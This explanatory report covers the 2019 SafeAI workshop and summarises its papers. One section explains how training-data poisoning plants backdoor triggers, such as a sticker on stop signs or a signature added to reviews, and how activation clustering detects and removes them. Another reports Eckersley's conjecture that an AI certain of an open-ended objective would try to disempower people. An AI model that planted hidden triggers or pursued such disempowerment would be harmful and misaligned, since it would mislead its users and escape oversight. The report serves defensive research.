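The chairs received 33 submissions for the first SafeAI. They accepted 12 papers for the sessions and 10 short papers for a poster display, and invited five talks, according to their report on the day, which Barash and colleagues published in AAAI's magazine.

### Submissions and proceedings

The chairs gave the acceptance rate as 39 percent, but 12 out of 33 is 36 percent. The number of short papers also differs slightly in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019), an entry in an online computer science bibliography, which lists 12 session papers, 9 short papers and one paper from an invited talk by Peter Eckersley. The total of 22 matches CSER's.

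Eckersley's paper could explain either discrepancy, but not both. If the chairs counted it as a short paper, they had 10 short papers. If they counted it as a full paper, they had 13 full papers, or 39 percent of the 33 submissions. The chairs may also have made a mistake, or a tenth short paper may have been left out of the proceedings by its authors' choice. In any of these cases, the chairs accepted about two-thirds of the submissions in some form.

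Hernández-Orallo sent the proceedings to CEUR-WS on 2 January 2019, and they went online on 20 January, according to the page for the volume that Espinoza and colleagues edited. Participants therefore had a week to read the papers before the meeting, which suited a program of short pitches and panels. The following year's proceedings came out 20 days after the workshop.

### Sessions and speakers

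The morning and afternoon each opened with a keynote. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, described its Assured Autonomy program. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, who had also presented at the 2016 AAAI workshop, spoke about "ethically bounded AI".

The session on autonomous systems had three papers. Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein wrote about systems that plan using a simplified model of the world and may do damage because of something the model leaves out. Shih-Yun Lo, Shani Alkoby and Peter Stone studied how robots should move around people and how to measure whether they do so safely. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using a virtual environment to make systems safely interruptible.

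In the session on AGI, Lê Nguyên Hoang proposed an approach to aligning AI systems from end to end. Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay argued that biological simulation and neuropsychology could help with AI safety.

Automated driving had its own session. Philip Koopman, who was the keynote speaker at WAISE, and Frank Fratrik asked how many driving conditions, objects and events developers must consider to ensure that a vehicle is safe. Saasha Nair and four colleagues proposed monitoring vehicles with "crash prediction networks". Nair, two of those colleagues and Daniel Auge later evaluated the idea in a driving simulator, and their paper won SafeAI's best paper award in 2021.

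A session on requirements had a paper by Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore on assuring the requirements for machine learning, and a survey by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues. The final session covered attacks on machine learning. It included the paper that won the award, a paper on image patches that fool object detectors, and another on what such attacks mean for accountability.

Three more speakers gave invited talks. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke about making systems robust to attacks. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London presented methods for determining which states a system controlled by a neural network can reach, a problem related to Huang's work on verification. Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI, spoke about value alignment.

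The best paper award went to a team of eight from IBM Research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed four other candidates: Eckersley's paper, the survey, and the papers by Banks and Ashmore and by Lo, Alkoby and Stone. Two of the chairs were therefore candidates for their own workshop's prize. It isn't clear who chose the winner. According to SafeAI's page on the 2020 award, the program committee picked five candidates that year and the participants voted. The 2019 procedure may have been the same.

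### Finding backdoors in a neural network

The winning paper was *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018). It concerns attacks on training data, which companies often collect from customers, crowdworkers or the public. Someone who can alter part of that data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

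In an earlier demonstration, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a network's training set and labeled them as speed limit signs. The trained network classified ordinary signs correctly, but it classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Normal testing doesn't reveal such a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network puts real speed limits and doctored stop signs in the same class for different reasons. It recognizes the features of a speed limit in one case, and those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the other. This difference should be visible in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce in response to an input. Their method looks for the difference in six steps:

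1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations in its last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort these records by class.
4. Reduce each record to ten numbers with a statistical technique called independent component analysis, because clustering works poorly on records with a very large number of values.
5. Divide each class into two clusters with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
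6. Check whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples. This step is necessary because the algorithm produces two clusters even when the data is clean.

The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and then have it classify the examples in that cluster. If the network gives most of them their original label, they are probably genuine. If it puts more of them into another class, they are probably poisoned examples that the attacker took from that class.

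Comparing the sizes of the clusters is faster. When an attacker had poisoned 15 percent of a class, one cluster usually contained about 15 percent of the examples. Clean classes tended to split more evenly, but some split 70 to 30, so this check could raise a false alarm if the defender thinks a large share of the data might be poisoned.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews. With 10 percent of the digit data poisoned, it separated poisoned from genuine examples with 99.97 percent accuracy. Clustering the images directly, without using the network's activations, was 58.6 percent accurate. The method made no errors on the traffic signs or the reviews. The poisoned reviews were positive reviews labeled as negative, with the signature "travelerthehorse" added at the end as the trigger.

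They also tested whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and accuracy was still 99.9 percent. They reasoned that the network has to learn to tell a 4 from a 7 but doesn't need to tell a 7 from an 8 once they share a label.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train a network from scratch. In a test with a third of the data poisoned, the error rate for each digit fell from more than 31 percent to 1.6 percent or less.

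These are excellent results, but the tasks were simple and the triggers were conspicuous. Chen and colleagues argued, without testing it, that an attacker with no control over the training process would find it hard to evade the method. Evasion is still a weak point in the research. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that combining two methods can detect backdoors under controlled conditions, but its tests did not include poisoning designed to escape detection.

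### Impossibility theorems and a single objective

Designers usually give a machine learning system one objective, a function that scores outcomes so the system can choose the best. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that this is a mistake when the system makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain moral principles that most people find obvious.

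The simplest of the theorems works roughly like this:

1. Start with a population in which everyone is equally and very happy.
2. Make all of them slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse, since everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
3. Now suppose that the same number of people are all equally well off, at a level just above that of the people who were added. If inequality is bad enough, this is at least as good.
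4. Make everyone in this equal population slightly better off, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is clearly an improvement.

The population in step 4 must therefore be better than the one in step 1. But most people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. If step 1 starts with that very happy population, the principles contradict each other. A system that ranks every outcome on one scale has to violate at least one of them.

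Eckersley considered several ways to avoid the conflict. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's choices contain the same conflict. A fixed exchange rate between total and average happiness can seem reasonable for today's population but not for a much larger one. Some philosophers give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into AI systems while people disagree so much about it.

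Eckersley preferred to make the objective uncertain. One way is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two steps in the cycle have to be uncertain, because if only one were, the remaining steps together would settle that comparison too.

Another way is to have the system assign a probability to each comparison, such as a 70 percent chance that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking violates at least one step in a cycle of *n* steps, so the probabilities of violating each step add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. In the four-comparison example above, the system must accept at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong about one of the principles.

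Such a system could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley admitted that a system has no ideal way to act when it can't compare its options.

The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear how much it matters for the systems Eckersley had in mind, such as software that allocates doctors' time. Arrhenius's theorems compare populations of different sizes, and many decisions by such systems don't noticeably change how many people will exist. Eckersley expected similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, but did not prove they occur.

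The paper ends with two conjectures about powerful AI systems, for which Eckersley offered only informal arguments. The first is that a system certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, since they might get in its way. The second is that a system with an uncertain objective will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of goals. These conjectures connect the paper's ethics to the long-term risks in the chairs' call.

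### A survey of what makes AI systems safer or riskier

In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues classified AI systems instead of the safety problems they cause. They were responding to a worry that safety research concentrated on too few kinds of system. Most work on reinforcement learning, for example, assumed that a system and its environment take turns, but a robot in the real world may have to respond at any moment.

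The survey begins with ten characteristics already known or strongly suspected to affect safety. Four are internal to the system: whether people can understand its goals and behavior, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself. Four concern the environment's effect on the system: whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can alter its own code or reward, whether it can change its own inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can intervene. The last two concern the system's effect on the environment: whether it can act physically, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm.

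The researchers then described a wider range of characteristics that might matter, in eight groups.

| Group | What it covers | Example of a safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What enters and leaves the system, and when | A system that only gives answers could still persuade someone to do harm |
| Computation | What the system is able to compute | A planner could get stuck in an endless loop and use more and more resources |
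| Integration | What the system depends on | A system that needs GPS could fail when it loses the signal |
| Anticipation | Whether it can predict the effects of its actions | A robot could hurt someone by misjudging how its arm will move |
| Supervision | How people correct it | Feedback could be rare or incomplete |
| Modification | How it can change, or others can change it | A late update could make earlier testing worthless |
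| Motivation | What goals it follows | Its goals could conflict with one another |
| Achievement | How people judge its success | The user and the company selling it could want different things |

This is a useful checklist, particularly for developers who haven't thought of a design choice as a safety decision. It doesn't show how much each characteristic matters, and the researchers did not claim it was complete. They also said they had not fully considered performance, autonomy and generality. This gap is surprising because two of the chairs co-wrote the survey, and their call had asked about generality.

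### How the program compared with the call

Sorting the 22 papers by title, or by session when the title is unclear, gives a rough picture of what the workshop covered.

| Subject | Session and invited papers | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles, robots and other autonomous systems | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AGI and value alignment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
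| Standards, principles and policy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Some papers could be classified differently. Counting Riedl and Harrison's work on interruption under AGI and alignment, for example, would bring that group to four. The "other" papers include the survey and posters on explaining a system's predictions, encrypted machine learning and addictive behavior in learning systems. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, who had presented their work on AI and mental disorders at WAISE, wrote the poster on addictive behavior.

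The workshop did more to bridge the divide between industry and academia than any of the other three named in the call. IBM researchers won the award, and speakers from IBM, Google and DARPA shared the program with university researchers. The workshop also brought short-term and long-term work together, though mostly in separate sessions. The survey connected the two more closely, because its categories apply to a thermostat as well as to a hypothetical AGI.

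The small number of papers on long-term problems was not unusual. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), 5 of the 35 papers accepted for the SafeML workshop that May were on long-term safety or value alignment. That is about 14 percent, roughly the same share as SafeAI's 3 out of 22.

The workshop did least to connect operational issues with policy. Only two papers were mainly about standards or principles, one on international standards for evaluating machine learning and one linking different sets of AI principles. Both were posters, so neither had a place on a panel. Rossi's keynote and the paper on accountability covered some of the same ground, but the workshop had no session on law, regulation or ethics. The chairs could choose only from the submissions they received, and some authors may have preferred to submit to AIES.

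It is harder to judge whether the workshop connected pragmatic solutions with the undefined "idealistic" ones. Eckersley's theorems and Koopman's driving conditions were certainly very different. But the chairs' report doesn't describe what people said on the panels, so we don't know whether the theorists and engineers learned much from each other.

Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, reported that SafeAI received 45 submissions that year, about a third more than in 2019. The chairs accepted 13 full papers, two talks and 15 posters, so nearly all the growth was in talks and posters. They again accepted two-thirds of the submissions overall, but only 29 percent as full papers. Attacks on machine learning still had a separate session, but automated driving and AGI no longer did. The new sessions were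 on assurance cases, the AI Safety Landscape, uncertainty, and fairness and bias, which the first call had left out.
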